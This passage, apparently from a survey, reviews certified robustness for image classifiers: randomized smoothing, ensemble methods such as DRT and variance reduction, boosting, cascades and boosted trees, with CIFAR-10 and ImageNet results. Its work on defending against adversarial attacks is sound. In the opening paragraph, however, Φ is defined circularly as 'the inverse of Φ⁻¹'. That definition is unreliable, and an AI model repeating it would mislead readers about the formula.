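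The proof works by finding the network that is easiest to fool among all those that label 90% of the copies "cat". With two classes, that network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. After a move of length d, it still labels a share Φ(1.28 − d/σ) of the copies "cat", where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. That share is 61% for a move of 0.5 and half for a move of 0.64. No formula that uses only p and q can guarantee a larger radius.

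A smoothed classifier is a vote in which one network votes on many noisy copies of a picture. Its vote shares change smoothly as the picture changes, unlike those in an ordinary vote. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so their formula is the bound m/(2L) for smooth scores, with L = 1/σ.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Testers typically have the network label 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and use a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all the copies get the same label, that bound is only 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

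On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. At a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

### Diverse gradients and large margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, asked when an ensemble has a larger certified radius than its members. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, let m be the average margin over a wrong class and g the length of the averaged gradient of that margin. If no member's gradient changes faster than β, then

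- the ensemble is robust within a distance r if g ≤ m/r − βr for every wrong class,
- it can be robust within r only if g ≤ m/r + βr for every wrong class.

Suppose two networks each have a margin of 0.4 and a gradient of length 0.5, with β = 0.02 and r = 1. The two thresholds are then 0.38 and 0.42. If the gradients point the same way, g is 0.5, which is above both thresholds, so the ensemble is not robust. If they are at right angles, g is 0.35, which is below both, so the ensemble is robust.

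Yang and colleagues conclude that diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for certified robustness. This is too strong, because small gradients would work as well as diverse ones. The theorem is also of little use at the distances that matter. Ordinary networks have a very large β, so Yang and colleagues smooth them with noise, which guarantees β ≤ 2/σ². With σ = 0.5, that bound is 8. A margin of probabilities cannot exceed 1, so with this bound the sufficient condition can never hold beyond r = 0.35, and the necessary condition always holds at r = 1. In their experiments, they instead certify the ensembles with the formula of Cohen and colleagues, and use the theorem to guide training.

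The resulting method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), trains the members together on noisy pictures. For every pair of members that both label a noisy picture correctly, it adds two penalties to the loss:

- the length of the sum of the two members' margin gradients,
- the runner-up's probability minus the correct class's probability, added up over the two members.

Unlike GAL's penalty, DRT's first loss term also shrinks when the gradients get shorter. DRT also benefits from certifying robustness in l2 distance, where gradients at right angles help more reliably than they do under an l-infinity limit.

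The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-110 networks. SmoothAdv is a form of adversarial training that attacks the smoothed classifier.

| Classifier | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, noise only | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Average of three | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Average of three with DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
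| One network, SmoothAdv | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Average of three | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Average of three with DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

Plain averaging gains about six points at radii of 0.5 and 1 for networks trained only with added noise, although Yang and colleagues call the gain from averaging marginal. DRT adds most at large radii, where versions of ADP and GAL adapted to smoothing did 6 to 10 points worse than DRT.

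On ImageNet, DRT with SmoothAdv raised the averaged ensemble's certified accuracy at a radius of 2 from 28.2% to 30.4%, but lowered it at a radius of 0.5 from 50.2% to 46.6%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by more than five points.

### How averaging widens the radius

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why even plain averaging helps. A smoothed classifier has a large radius if noise rarely changes the network's answer. The correct class's lead on a noisy picture varies for two reasons: the random noise, and the random starting weights and other accidents of training. If k networks have a correlation of ζ, averaging them multiplies the variance by

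(1 + ζ × (k − 1)) / k

For ResNet-20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, Horváth and colleagues measured a ζ of about 0.82 for the noise and about 0 for training. With ten networks, the variance from noise falls to (1 + 0.82 × 9)/10 = 84% of its original value, and the variance from training falls to 10%. Adding more networks cannot reduce the variance from noise below about 82% of its original value, because noise affects the networks' outputs in much the same way.

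Suppose there are two classes, σ = 0.25, and the correct class leads by 1 on average, with noise and training each contributing 0.5 to the variance of that lead. Once training has finished, its effect on a given picture is fixed, so the certified radius is σ times the correct class's lead on that picture, divided by the standard deviation from noise.

| Effect of training on this picture's lead | Radius, one network | Radius, average of ten |
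|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.60 | 0.47 |

For a typical picture, the radius grows by only 9%. The main benefit is for pictures that a single network happens to have learned badly, where the radius triples. The radius shrinks somewhat for pictures that the network learned unusually well.

"Consistency" training penalises a network for classifying noisy copies of the same image differently. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, ten ResNet-110s had the following certified accuracy.

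| Training | Networks | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% | 0.535 |
| Noise only | 10 | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 0.648 |
| Consistency | 1 | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% | 0.708 |
| Consistency | 10 | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% | 0.756 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% | 0.707 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% | 0.730 |

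Ensembling raises the average radius by 21% for networks trained only with noise, but by 7% and 3% for those trained with the two better methods. This fits the suspicion that ensembles gain less as their members become more robust. In some cases, small networks can still replace a large one. Three ResNet-20s trained with noise had a larger average radius than one ResNet-110, though together they have less than half its parameters.

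Labelling 100,000 noisy copies of one picture with ten networks takes a million passes. Giving a single network ten times as many copies would take the same number of passes but help much less, because extra copies only make the estimate of p more precise and leave p unchanged. Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation in two ways. They start with 100 copies and move on to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only if the result is still unclear. They also run five of the ten networks first and stop if those agree. Together these steps made certification 10 to 67 times faster, provided the tester fixes the radius in advance.

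### Boosting smoothed classifiers

Abernethy and colleagues applied their greedy robust boosting to smoothed networks. They compared ensembles of five networks with a single ResNet-110 trained with SmoothAdv, again on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-110 | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| Five boosted ResNet-20s | 55.3% | 33% | 27.6% | 16.1% |
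| Five boosted ResNet-32s | 57.4% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 17.8% |

The ResNet-32s roughly match the single network, and the ResNet-20s fall short of it. Boosting shortens training here but doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

The first row also makes DRT look less impressive. At a radius of 1.5, Yang and colleagues compared DRT's 30.3% with 21.9% for a single SmoothAdv network, a lead of about eight points. Abernethy and colleagues list 29% for a network of the same design, and Horváth and colleagues measured 28%. Against those baselines DRT leads by only one or two points, though the test samples and training settings differ.

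Certificates for the members can also give a certificate for their majority vote. In a theorem by Abernethy and colleagues, each member outputs a label and a radius within which that label cannot change. Suppose five networks with equal votes all classify an input as "cat", with radii of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. An attacker who moves the input by less than 0.5 can change at most two votes, so the majority is safe up to 0.5.

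This calculation assumes that one perturbation can fool every member whose radius it exceeds, so it does not account for members having weaknesses in different places. It would certify nothing for the rules that each fail on one short interval, although their vote is always right.

Mangal and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the usual certificate for a cascade of certified networks is unsound. For example, the first network may fail to certify a picture, so the cascade uses the second network, which certifies it as "cat". At a nearby point, the first network may succeed and certify "dog". The cascade's answer then changes within the distance that was certified as safe.

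### Boosted trees

Exact proofs are practical for much simpler base classifiers. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, build boosted ensembles of stumps and trees with robustness certificates. Each stump tests a single input value, and under an l-infinity limit the attacker can change every value independently. The worst case for the ensemble is therefore the sum of the worst cases for the separate values. If ten stumps test the same value, their thresholds divide it into at most 11 ranges to check. Larger trees combine several values, so adding the worst cases for each tree gives only a lower bound on the margin.

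*Derandomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* calculates the exact distribution of a stump ensemble's output under noise, so smoothing needs no random sampling and no allowance for sampling error. These methods suit tables of numbers better than photographs, because a single pixel reveals little about a photograph's class.

### How far proofs lag behind attacks

Recent work still relies on smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before a classifier labels the image. Horváth and colleagues had found that averaging several classifiers with denoisers raised the average radius by up to 17% over the best member.

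*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains each member with a different amount of noise, so that adversarial examples transfer less well between members. It gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy when the perturbations are large. The paper reports higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods on three datasets, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of networks. CEAR also uses distillation and extra noise to hide gradients. A certificate already covers an attacker who knows everything about the ensemble, so hiding gradients doesn't strengthen it. Distillation and the extra noise therefore help only if they make the members more accurate under noise.

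Smoothing certifies robustness within an l2 distance, while the usual CIFAR-10 test has an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The largest change that limit allows, 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values, has an l2 size of (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74, so a certificate at a radius of 1.75 covers the usual test. At that radius, the ten SmoothAdv networks of Horváth and colleagues had 25.0% certified accuracy, close to certified RobBoost's 25.7%. The l2 certificate also covers many perturbations that the usual test forbids, so it is stricter than necessary.

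By comparison, five margin-boosted ResNet-18s kept 54.4% accuracy under PGD-20, and the best single transformer kept 75.0% under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is about 29 points below the first and 50 points below the second. Loose proofs explain only part of these gaps, since PGD left the RobBoost ensemble with 30.9% accuracy, about five points above its certified figure. Most of the difference exists because networks that are easy to certify are weaker classifiers.

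Smoothing could provide certificates for the margin-boosted ensemble, since the formula assumes nothing about the underlying classifier. But the certified radius would depend on how well the ensemble labels very noisy pictures, and MRBoost.NN does not train it to do that.
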